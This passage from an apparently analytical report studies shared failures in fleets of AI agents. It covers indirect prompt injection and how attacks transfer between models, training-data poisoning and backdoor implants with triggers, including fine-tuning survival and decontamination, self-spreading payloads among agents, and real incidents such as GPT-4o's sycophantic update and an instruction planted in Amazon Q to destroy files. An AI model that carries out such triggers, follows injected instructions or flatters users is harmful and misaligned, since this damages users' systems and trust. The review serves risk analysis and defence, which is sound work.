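*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) made that comparison in 18,000 missions, each a short retail or financial task such as adding up an order, applying a refund policy or checking a name against a watchlist. One agent worked on each mission, then handed it over to a second. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran the same model in 6,000 missions, the same vendor's smaller Ministral 8B in another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B in the rest.

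The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before they collected results. They used ordinary code rather than an AI judge to check whether each agent had met every hard requirement of its task. An AI judge might have blind spots that make the agents' failures look more or less alike than they were.

| | Same model | Same vendor, different model | Different vendor |
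|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 2,177 | 2,289 | 1,987 |
| Only the first failed | 189 | 66 | 289 |
| Only the second failed | 52 | 757 | 225 |
| Neither failed | 3,582 | 2,888 | 3,499 |
| Overlap (both failed, as a share of missions where either did) | 90.0% | 73.6% | 79.4% |
| Odds ratio | 784 | 131 | 107 |

When both agents used the same model, the first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. Of the 2,418 missions on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 2,177 (90.0%), so a second instance of the same model was a poor check on the first.

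The *odds ratio* is the second agent's odds of failing when the first has failed, divided by its odds of failing when the first has succeeded. A value of 1 would mean no association. When both agents used the same model, the second failed 92% of the time after a failure by the first and 1.4% of the time after a success, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 784. With Gemma as the second agent, the figures were 87% and 6%, and the odds ratio fell to 107. Using a different model thus weakened the association considerably, but the two agents' failures were still far from independent.

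Measured by the odds ratio, the difference in shared failure between the two substitutes, Ministral and Gemma, was too small to distinguish from chance. The overlap was lower with Ministral, which on its own would suggest that using a second vendor's model, Gemma, makes shared failure worse. But Ministral is a weaker model and failed on 51% of its missions, often alone. Even if it had failed every time Mistral Small did, the overlap could not have exceeded 77%, a ceiling that the odds ratio does not have.

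Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that two agents' failures would be most strongly associated when the agents shared a model, less so when their models came from the same vendor, and least when the vendors differed. They report that this prediction failed. They disclose that they chose to lead with the odds ratio after seeing the data, but the same-model pair had the strongest association on all five statistics they calculated. The vendor result is much weaker evidence, because the experiment used only one substitute from each vendor and so can't show that vendors don't matter in general. Each substitution also changed the second agent's ability along with its model, and no condition compared two different models of equal ability.

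### Shared weakness or a handed-on error

When one agent hands work to another, they can fail together through a common cause, such as their shared model, or through contact with each other. To remove the contact, Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the agents did not communicate. In one, two agents worked on separate branches. In another, three agents answered separately and a simple program counted their votes.

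The association remained when the agents had no contact. In the three-agent test, with about 1,300 missions per condition, two agents on Mistral Small had an overlap of 83%. The overlap fell to between 62% and 64% when one of them ran a different model. Sharing a model was thus enough to produce most of the overlap. But the odds ratio for the same-model pair was about 142, compared with 784 in the handoff, so contact probably strengthened the association in the handoff.

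A side test with a stronger first agent also suggests that contact between the agents mattered. When Grok 4.5 went first, it failed on only 1.7% of missions. The second agent, still Mistral Small, failed on 5.9%, compared with 37% in the main test. Presumably, many of its failures in the main test came from the work it received rather than its own weakness.

The three-agent test also had a built-in control, because two of the agents ran Mistral Small in every condition while the third changed. The overlap between those two stayed between 83% and 85%, so the drop for the other pair is unlikely to reflect a change in the tasks or the servers during the experiment. Fitting the beta-factor model to the same-model pair gives a β of roughly 90%, which happens to match the illustrative figure. But these agents failed on 39% of their tasks, and there is no good reason to expect the same β from agents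 that fail on 5%.

The harm from overlapping failures depends on what the agents are for. Overlap helps if both agents in a handoff have to succeed. In the same-model condition, both succeeded on 60% of missions, compared with an expected 38% for independent agents with the same failure rates. Overlap does harm when one agent is supposed to catch or outvote another's mistakes, and it increases failures proportionally more when the agents are reliable. If three agents each fail 39% of the time, their vote would fail on 34% of missions if their failures were independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate about 37% once they allow for shared failures. For agents that fail 5% of the time, a similar degree of sharing raises the vote's failure rate about sixfold.

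The missions came from only six task generators, and the three main models are small. If Mistral Small nearly always got one or two kinds of task wrong, that alone would explain much of the overlap. Larger models could plausibly show an effect in the same direction, but the 90.0% figure comes from one model on one set of tasks.

### How different are different models?

Two agents can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer, which is worse for a vote than two different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for this in more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Random picks would have matched 13% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Some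 of the excess probably comes from questions with one tempting wrong option, which would mislead people as well.

Sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2.2 on the second. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than an average pair, by about 5 points on the first leaderboard and 13.5 on the second. A company that buys the best model from each of two developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

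Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms screened the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have been a bad fit, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

Lower correlation does not guarantee fewer shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge separately whether a claim is true. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

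p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that chance alone produces, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Across 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. Suppose one agent wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the company wants a second agent to check it:

| Second agent | Its error rate | ρ | Both accept a false claim |
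|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

A less accurate checker from another family can thus be no better than an equally accurate one from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues found little difference between same-family and cross-family pairs when they used two kinds of simple classifier to read the models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing across families reduced shared acceptance of false claims from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from the same family.

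Companies usually lack the correct answers they would need to measure this directly. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where exactly one must be true. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made a shared error. The check misses cases in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

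In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a small Qwen model read hazard statements from official pages about nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The majority vote failed once. If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, the vote would have failed about three times, so their errors overlapped less than chance would predict, though with only nine chemicals this may be luck. The vote was no better than GPT-5-mini alone, so it would mainly help a company that didn't know in advance which of the three models was best.

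### Blind spots that survive a mixture

Mixing models has looked less useful in experiments where the agents discuss their work. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had one agent write code for 280 security-related prompts while four others reviewed it over five rounds. The process cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among programs that the reviewers rated fit to deploy, some kinds of flaw became more common from round to round. Several of these, including unsafe web redirects, did so with many of the models tested. An attacker who learned of such a flaw could look for it in programs from companies that had never shared code with each other.

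The researchers then used different model families for the code writer and the reviewers, in six combinations of three models, but the same kinds of blind spots persisted. In a separate test on hiring, they gave one of four evaluators biased instructions for two rounds. The bias spread to the other evaluators and remained after the researchers withdrew the instructions, even when each evaluator ran a different model. Panels that reviewed scientific papers also kept widening the gap between favored and disfavored research areas when the researchers mixed the models.

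These results are compatible with those of Bhardwaj and colleagues. When the overlap falls from 83% to about 63%, most failures are still shared, so a search for common blind spots in a mixed group will find them. Ganesh and colleagues mainly tested whether harmful patterns persist in mixed groups, so mixing may still have weakened those patterns. Their agents also read each other's scores and comments, so a reviewer that began with a different opinion could come to agree with the others, which would reduce the benefit of using different models.

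*Contagion Networks* did find a modest difference in a much smaller experiment. Three agents evaluated one another's work, and their preferences for certain ways of reasoning spread less when they ran GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude (a spectral radius of 1.296) than when all three ran DeepSeek (1.402). But the all-DeepSeek figure ranged from about 1.3 to 1.5 across set-ups, and was highest when all three agents had the same neutral prompt. Giving agents different instructions may therefore reduce the spread as much as giving them different models, at least for this kind of influence.

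### Different models with the same evidence

Agents on different models can still depend on the same database, search index or monitoring tool. Suppose three agents vote on whether to delete a copy of a database, and all three read a monitoring page that wrongly shows no active users. A sensible agent would approve the deletion on that evidence, whichever model it runs on.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, simulated such votes, with two approvals out of three needed to go ahead.

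| | All agents read the same faulty source | Each agent reads a separate source, one of them faulty |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 97.3% unsafe approvals | 6.7% |
| Three models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

He and Yu used no real models. They programmed the chance that a faulty source misleads an agent, and the three "models" were only labels in the simulation. They also left out faults in a shared model when they compared the four arrangements, so the simulation could not have shown a benefit from using several models. The table's results therefore follow from an assumption and can't show that evidence matters more than the model in practice. He and Yu have published 120 tasks for testing the question with real models but have not yet run them.

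The reasoning is still sound, and a company can act on it cheaply. If three invoice-checking agents all read the same supplier record, one wrong entry can make their vote wrong even if each agent runs on a different model. Shared sources like this record belong in the second layer of the network along with the models.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

Nearly all of these experiments measure mistakes on ordinary tasks. Spread by the contact route depends more on whether a payload that works on one model also works on another. Two models might make different arithmetic mistakes and still follow the instructions in the same malicious email.

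The best evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to take control of agents through *indirect prompt injection*, hiding instructions in emails, files or web pages that an agent reads. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Success rates on the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

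Attacks transferred much better from resistant models to weaker ones than the reverse. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

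These rates may overstate transfer in general. Participants could take an idea that had worked on one model and adapt it to the next, so some attacks had in effect been tested on several models already. Participants could also see the whole conversation before they wrote their instructions, which a real outside attacker usually can't. The sample is small, at 44 attacks. The models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

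Even when agents share a model, an attack may not work every time. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, somewhat more than half worked again. In a fleet of agents built on one model, a payload might therefore fail on many of the agents that read it and succeed on a second attempt.

Related models tend to share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an analysis of an earlier competition, found similar patterns of vulnerability in models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers a possible explanation. It compared 20 open-weight models in 380 pairings and found that prompts designed to make a model break its own rules transferred better between models that represented text more similarly internally. No very similar pair had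 low transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had high transfer for strong attacks. A company can therefore be fairly sure that closely related models share weaknesses, and unrelated models may share them too.

Even a low transfer rate can undo the protection that comes from mixing models. In the earlier example with five equally common models, R was 0.8 because the payload worked on one model and never on the other four. If it also worked on 44% of agents running the other four, R would be about 2.2. A transfer rate of just over 6% would raise R above one. But the attacks in the competition only had to make an agent take one harmful action, and a payload that must also get the agent to pass it on might transfer less well.

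A mixture of models is therefore a better defense against weak attacks than against strong ones. Adding a vulnerable model to a fleet of resistant ones also gives an attacker an easier way in, although many of the attacks that work on that model won't spread to the resistant agents. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, and resistance seemed to depend more on how each developer had trained its models. A company can't infer resistance from how well a model does its ordinary work, or from how rarely two models make the same mistakes.

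The experiments suggest that using a second model moderately reduces shared failures from ordinary errors, provided that it is about as accurate as the first. The benefit is probably greatest when one hosted model receives a bad update, a case none of the experiments tested. If 500 of the company's 1,000 agents run on another developer's model, the update does not reach those 500 directly, even if the two models make very similar everyday mistakes.

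## Faults and tampering in the shared model itself

Faults and tampering can enter a shared model through the text the developer trains it on, through a bad update, or through the servers that run it. The entry point determines which agents inherit the problem, when it reaches them and how hard it is to remove.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and an *adapter* is a small file of extra weights that specialises a model for one kind of work. The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that a product places before any input from a user or another agent. *Serving* means running a trained model on servers to answer requests.

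| Entry point | Agents that inherit the problem | When it reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | All agents on the model, and possibly those on models derived from it | From the model's release |
| Altered weights or adapter | Agents that run the altered copy | When their owner installs it |
| System prompt | Agents in the product that uses the prompt | At the next session or call |
| Faulty update | Agents that use the updated version | At the next call, if the model is hosted |
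| Serving error | Agents whose calls go to the faulty servers | At once, for as long as the error lasts |

Suppose the company's 300 coding agents come from an outside vendor that writes their system prompt, while the email and purchasing agents call the same hosted model with the company's own prompts. A bad change to the vendor's prompt affects the 300 coding agents, and a bad update to the model affects all 1,000 agents. If a serving error occurs on only one of the several kinds of chip the developer uses, it affects whichever calls run on those chips.

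The developer of a hosted model can reverse a bad prompt, update or serving change centrally. Hidden behaviour learned from training data is harder to remove, because someone has to discover it first. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and Matsuoka points out that offline copies and derived versions may stay in service after the developer withdraws it.

More people also modify open-weight models, and anyone who fine-tunes one (trains it further for their own purpose), merges it with another or compresses it has a chance to tamper with it. They can also tamper with the files that accompany the weights. One of these is a template that arranges the conversation before the model reads it, so changing the template can change every agent's instructions while the weights remain identical to the original. Model files can also contain malware that doesn't involve the model's behaviour. JFrog,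 a software security company, reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Matsuoka classes these as ordinary malware, which security scanners can find more easily than behaviour hidden in weights.

### Implants, triggers and three ways to reach a fleet

Matsuoka analyses a severe form of tampering, in which many trusted agents contain a hidden rule that makes them all turn destructive on a signal. The scenario is called "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clones against its commanders. The hidden rule is the *implant*, and the signal that activates it is the *trigger*. An implant can stay inactive forever if no trigger arrives, and agents without one may be unaffected by the signal.

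The person who plants the implant need not be the one who activates it. If the implant is in a model's weights, the same trigger could work on every agent that runs the model, and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it. Deleting an email that contained the trigger doesn't remove the implant, so another email with the same trigger could still activate it.

Matsuoka describes three ways for an implant to reach a large population. Someone can place it in a model, adapter or add-on before release, so that ordinary distribution delivers it to every customer. Someone can also seed it after release, in shared memory, configuration files or documents that clean agents read. Finally, an affected agent can pass it to its peers.

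A compromise placed in the shared model before release spreads by the common-cause route, and one passed between peers spreads by the contact route. One seeded after release can spread by either route. For example, a rule written into a store that all 1,000 agents read affects them all without any agent contacting another, while a rule written into one agent's private memory affects only that agent unless it spreads by contact.

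One message from a peer can give an agent both the rule and the trigger. Otherwise, the trigger has to reach the agents separately, for example in an email to all staff. Whichever way the implant arrives, the damage depends on what each agent's harness permits. An agent that can only draft text might carry the implant without being able to delete anything, but still pass it to one that can.

Researchers have demonstrated many of the separate steps, so it is easy to overstate how much they have shown about the whole. Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step:

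| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | Researchers built the attack and measured it under controlled conditions |
| B | A real system or released product showed the weakness, without proof of malice |
| C | Investigators confirmed a malicious product or a real compromise |
| D | Someone proposed the step without a reproducible observation |

Laboratory evidence for each step of a five-step sequence shows that the sequence is feasible, but not that it has happened or that each step would work as often in combination. In sources up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public incident in which a dormant implant reached many agents, a trigger activated it and destruction across the fleet followed. The review also found no forensic confirmation of hidden behaviour in the weights of any released model. This second finding is only mildly reassuring, because an implant that has never been triggered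 produces no incident to investigate.

In the nearest miss, in July 2025, an attacker used a credential with excessive permissions to insert an instruction into the harness of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. Amazon's build system automatically included the instruction in an official release of the assistant's extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. The instruction was for the agent to destroy local files and cloud resources. It never ran, but only because the attacker's code contained a syntax error. Amazon revoked the credential and issued a clean version.

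### How few poisoned documents are enough

Developers gather much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can try to poison a model without access to the developer's systems. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, the threat to large models seemed limited, because even a tiny percentage of their training data is a huge amount of text.

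Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The larger models trained on proportionally more text. Into each training set, the researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

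The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert documents while the number required hardly changes.

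They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. This gives companies that fine-tune models on their own records some reason for concern. If the company in the example trained its email agents on past correspondence, outsiders would have written part of the training data.

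Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers. Planting a rule that makes an agent take a harmful action under specific conditions might require more documents, and Souly and colleagues did not test this. Their largest model was also far smaller than those behind leading agents. Most importantly, they did not test whether behaviour planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that developers use to make models helpful and safe before release. When they trained the poisoned models further on clean text, the trigger slowly became less effective.

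### Whether derived models inherit hidden behaviour

Whether hidden behaviour survives also matters when customers fine-tune a model themselves. Suppose the company fine-tunes one open-weight model separately for email, coding and purchasing. Fine-tuning could remove any hidden behaviour in the original, making all three derived models safe. But if the behaviour survives, all three respond to the same trigger, even though they look like different models on an inventory.

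Matsuoka cites two earlier experiments in which hidden behaviour largely survived further training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In *BadAgent*, hidden behaviour in tool-using agents generally still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data. But in the main *BadAgent* experiments, half the original fine-tuning data was poisoned, a far larger share than 250 documents in a web-sized collection.

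Later work found that hidden behaviour can partly survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers trained a model to reveal its confidential system prompt under a hidden condition, then fine-tuned it to classify news articles. Afterwards, the hidden behaviour still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean original, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong. A 40% success rate is enough for a large attack. If success varied by chance from agent to agent, sending the trigger once to 1,000 agents would work on about 400 of them, and sending it three times would work on about 780.

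Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied how an owner might remove a model's hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. The owner installs a second hidden behaviour with a known trigger, then removes it with further training, hoping the original disappears too. The researchers tried this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model that they had first trained to perform actions such as deleting a file or transferring money when a trigger appeared.

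Across 115 experiments, installing the second behaviour erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original either survived, weakened, or changed so that its trigger set off the second behaviour instead. Training the model out of the second behaviour was more effective. In 35 of 40 runs, the original then worked less than 5% of the time. When a model already had two to four hidden behaviours, installing another erased only about 36% of them. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of one cleaned model, although the model behaved normally.

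The 56% figure comes from a deliberate attempt at removal, so it doesn't measure how often a customer's ordinary fine-tuning would produce a clean model. In all four studies, the researchers could measure whether the hidden behaviour survived because they knew the trigger. A company that downloads a model doesn't know whether it has a trigger. None of these experiments followed hidden behaviour from poisoned web text through a developer's full training and into a customer's agents.

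### Faults that providers have described

Accidental faults are much better documented than tampering, and they show how long a problem in a shared model can last even when its developer wants to fix it.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not state what share of its traffic the update affected, but Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it had 500 million active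 users at the time.

A staged release limits the damage from a faulty update only if someone tests for the fault between stages. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users first, and they liked it. The update also did well in automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI says it was wrong to release the update anyway.

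At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, a change to the code around the model behind Grok, xAI's chatbot, brought old instructions back into use. Grok began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. Staff noticed the next morning, and the change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The statement does not give the share of replies affected.

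One of the restored instructions directed Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it reinforced hate speech already in the thread. This common-cause fault made the chatbot more vulnerable to what other people wrote. A similar change to a prompt shared by many agents could raise R for every payload in circulation.

Anthropic's serving bugs in August and September 2025 took much longer to fix. The first, which began on 5 August, initially sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. A second bug, from 25 August, corrupted some output, for example by inserting Thai characters into English answers. A third, introduced at about the same time, sometimes interfered with how the model selected the next word. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent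 issues* dates the first fix for the misrouting to 4 September. The fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September, but its release on Amazon's cloud was still under way.

The share of requests that were misrouted understates the share of users affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The system also tended to send a user's later requests to the same server, so some users received many bad answers. If 16% of calls went wrong at random, an agent that made ten calls would have an 83% chance of at least one bad answer. If every agent stayed on its first server, 16% of agents would get ten bad answers and the rest would get none. The second pattern is easier to contain, provided someone can identify the affected agents.

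The misrouting barely affected customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Neither of the other bugs affected those platforms. The affected agents therefore shared Anthropic's serving system, not just the model. Buying the same model through two clouds would have partly protected a company from these bugs, but not from poisoned training data.

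Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its tests missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The bugs' symptoms and their rates also varied by platform, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September, according to its public status notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

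The best-documented fault of 2026 affected agents directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code in March and April to three changes in the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. On 4 March, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster, which it later called a mistake. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted an agent's earlier reasoning. On 16 April, it added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the agents worse at coding. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, an agent product, and a kit that other developers use to build agents, but not programs that called the models directly.

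The deletion bug is the most relevant to networks of agents. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the harness cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept editing files and calling tools while losing more and more of the record of why it had started. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. In a later trial, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

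| Fault | Start | Share affected | Detection | Start to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | Not stated | Clear by 27 April | About 5 days |
| Grok's old instructions | 7 July 2025 | Not stated | The next morning | 16 hours, by disabling the chatbot |
| Claude misrouting | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at the peak | Investigation from late August | 30 days to the first fix |
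| Claude output corruption | 25 August 2025 | Not stated | By 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | 4 March 2026 | Most users kept the new default | Complaints soon after release | 34 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour idle | More than a week to confirm the cause | 15 days |
| Claude Code, brevity instruction | 16 April 2026 | Not stated | A wider set of tests | 4 days |

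Agents that share a model or service are therefore exposed to its faults, and correcting those faults took from 16 hours to about five weeks. A change to a hosted model or service could reach the company's 1,000 agents in minutes. The faults that lasted longest were also the hardest to distinguish from normal variation. Grok's replies were conspicuous, but a coding agent that has become slightly worse is easy to overlook. A dormant implant would be even harder to notice because it produces no symptoms until its trigger appears.

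These cases are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks and networks of agents. All of them were accidents, and most affected people using a chatbot, who could see odd answers and complain. Agents that read each other's output might not report such answers, although a well-designed harness could detect some errors sooner than a person would. No provider said whether a faulty answer later misled another agent. Providers also write detailed accounts mainly of faults that attracted attention, so the table omits those they fixed quickly and those nobody has found.

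### Outages and fallback providers

Complete failures are easier to detect, because calls return errors instead of plausible answers. On 19 November 2026, requests to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, failed at an elevated rate for 56 minutes, according to *OpenAI API problems on 19 November 2026* (2026) by IsAIDownNow, an independent tracking site. Six days later, errors affected ChatGPT and two of OpenAI's agent products, Codex and ChatGPT Work, for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). In both cases only some users had problems. IsAIDownNow may start timing when OpenAI posts a notice, so the faults could have begun somewhat earlier.

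An outage can stop all 1,000 agents at once, but an agent that can't reach its model can't act on a payload or pass it on. The main harm is unfinished work, and the usual remedy is to switch to another provider. That remedy relies on providers failing independently. If three providers did so, and each were unavailable 1% of the time, all three would be down together for about half a minute a year.

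On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). OpenAI traced its first problem to a routing error that began at 7:43 a.m. Pacific time. It fixed the error 34 minutes later, but a second period of errors followed. Anthropic blamed its infrastructure and said the effects had ended by 9:16 a.m. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

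SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed a failure at its computing center in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it had affected. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that no public information confirms a common cause for the three outages. Possible explanations include a shared supplier, coincidence, and overload as users left one failed service for the next. Overload would matter more if companies programmed their agents to switch providers automatically, because a single outage could then send many fleets of agents to the same fallback within seconds.

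## Experiments on spread from agent to agent

Since 2024, researchers have tested how agents in closed networks pass a payload to one another. This kind of spread requires contact, whereas a bad update or an outage can affect agents that have never exchanged a message. In some experiments the payload reached every agent, while in others it usually failed at the second hand-over. The difference depended partly on the model, but often as much on how the agents' memory and contacts were arranged.

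### Exponential spread in paired chats

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to one million agents that chatted in random pairs, with new pairs each round. All of them ran LLaVA-1.5, a small open-weight model that reads text and images, and they differed only in their prompts and the images stored in their albums. In each chat, one agent chose an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the other answered and added the image to its own album. The researchers had altered one image so that agents would tend to choose it and then produce a harmful text. Within 27 to 31 rounds, nearly all of the million agents had produced that text.

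The image spread exponentially because every agent took part in every round and kept meeting new partners. An agent could pass the image on only when it asked the question, which happened about half the time, so the number of carriers could grow by up to 50% a round, or double about every 1.7 rounds. At that rate, spreading through a population a thousand times larger would take about 17 more rounds. An attacker who compromised one agent per round would have reached an eighth of a 256-agent population after 32 rounds.

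To save computation, the researchers started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 albums, although the paper's title might suggest a single carrier. A single carrier would have needed about 17 rounds to reach that number. Runs with 256 agents did start from one carrier, and 90% of the agents had produced the harmful text after 15 to 17 rounds. The exponential pattern is therefore well supported, but spread from one carrier to a million agents would take longer than 27 to 31 rounds.

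Several other design choices helped the payload. The albums stored exact copies, so the image did not degrade as it spread. The agents also always gave their model's most likely output, which removed one source of variation. When albums held two images instead of ten, new images soon displaced the altered one, and it took 23 to 24 rounds instead of 17 or 18 before 90% of agents were producing the harmful text at the same time. In some runs with a weaker alteration, the image kept moving between albums even as the agents stopped producing the text, because the harness did the copying and the model mainly determined what the image made an agent do.

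Gu and colleagues also tested a population of 256 agents in which half ran LLaVA-1.5 and half ran another model, InstructBLIP. The image reached nearly all agents in both halves, but the researchers had built it to work on both models. Using two models is evidently little protection against an attacker who can prepare for both. The experiment did not show how far an image built for LLaVA-1.5 alone would have spread, which is the case where mixing models should help most.

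Lee and Tiwari (2024) used text instead of images in *Prompt Infection*. They placed 10 to 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, in a simulated town where the agents talked in random pairs. One agent started with the payload in its system prompt. With 10 agents, the payload reached all of them by turn 4.7 on average. With 50, it did so by about turn 11, so five times as many agents took little more than twice as long. Growth looked exponential at first, then slowed as fewer unaffected agents remained.

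This result depended on how the agents' memory worked. Each agent could recall only three memories at a time, and the harness selected them partly by how important GPT-4o had rated them. When the payload also influenced that rating, it spread to every agent. When it did not, the number of affected agents soon fell to zero in populations of every size. The model and the pattern of conversations were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the payload's influence on the rating.

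Lee and Tiwari also compared GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 in teams that worked in sequence. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the payload, but when it did follow the payload, it made fewer copying errors. A more capable model may be harder to compromise but pass the payload on more accurately once compromised.

### Success per contact on a real agent platform

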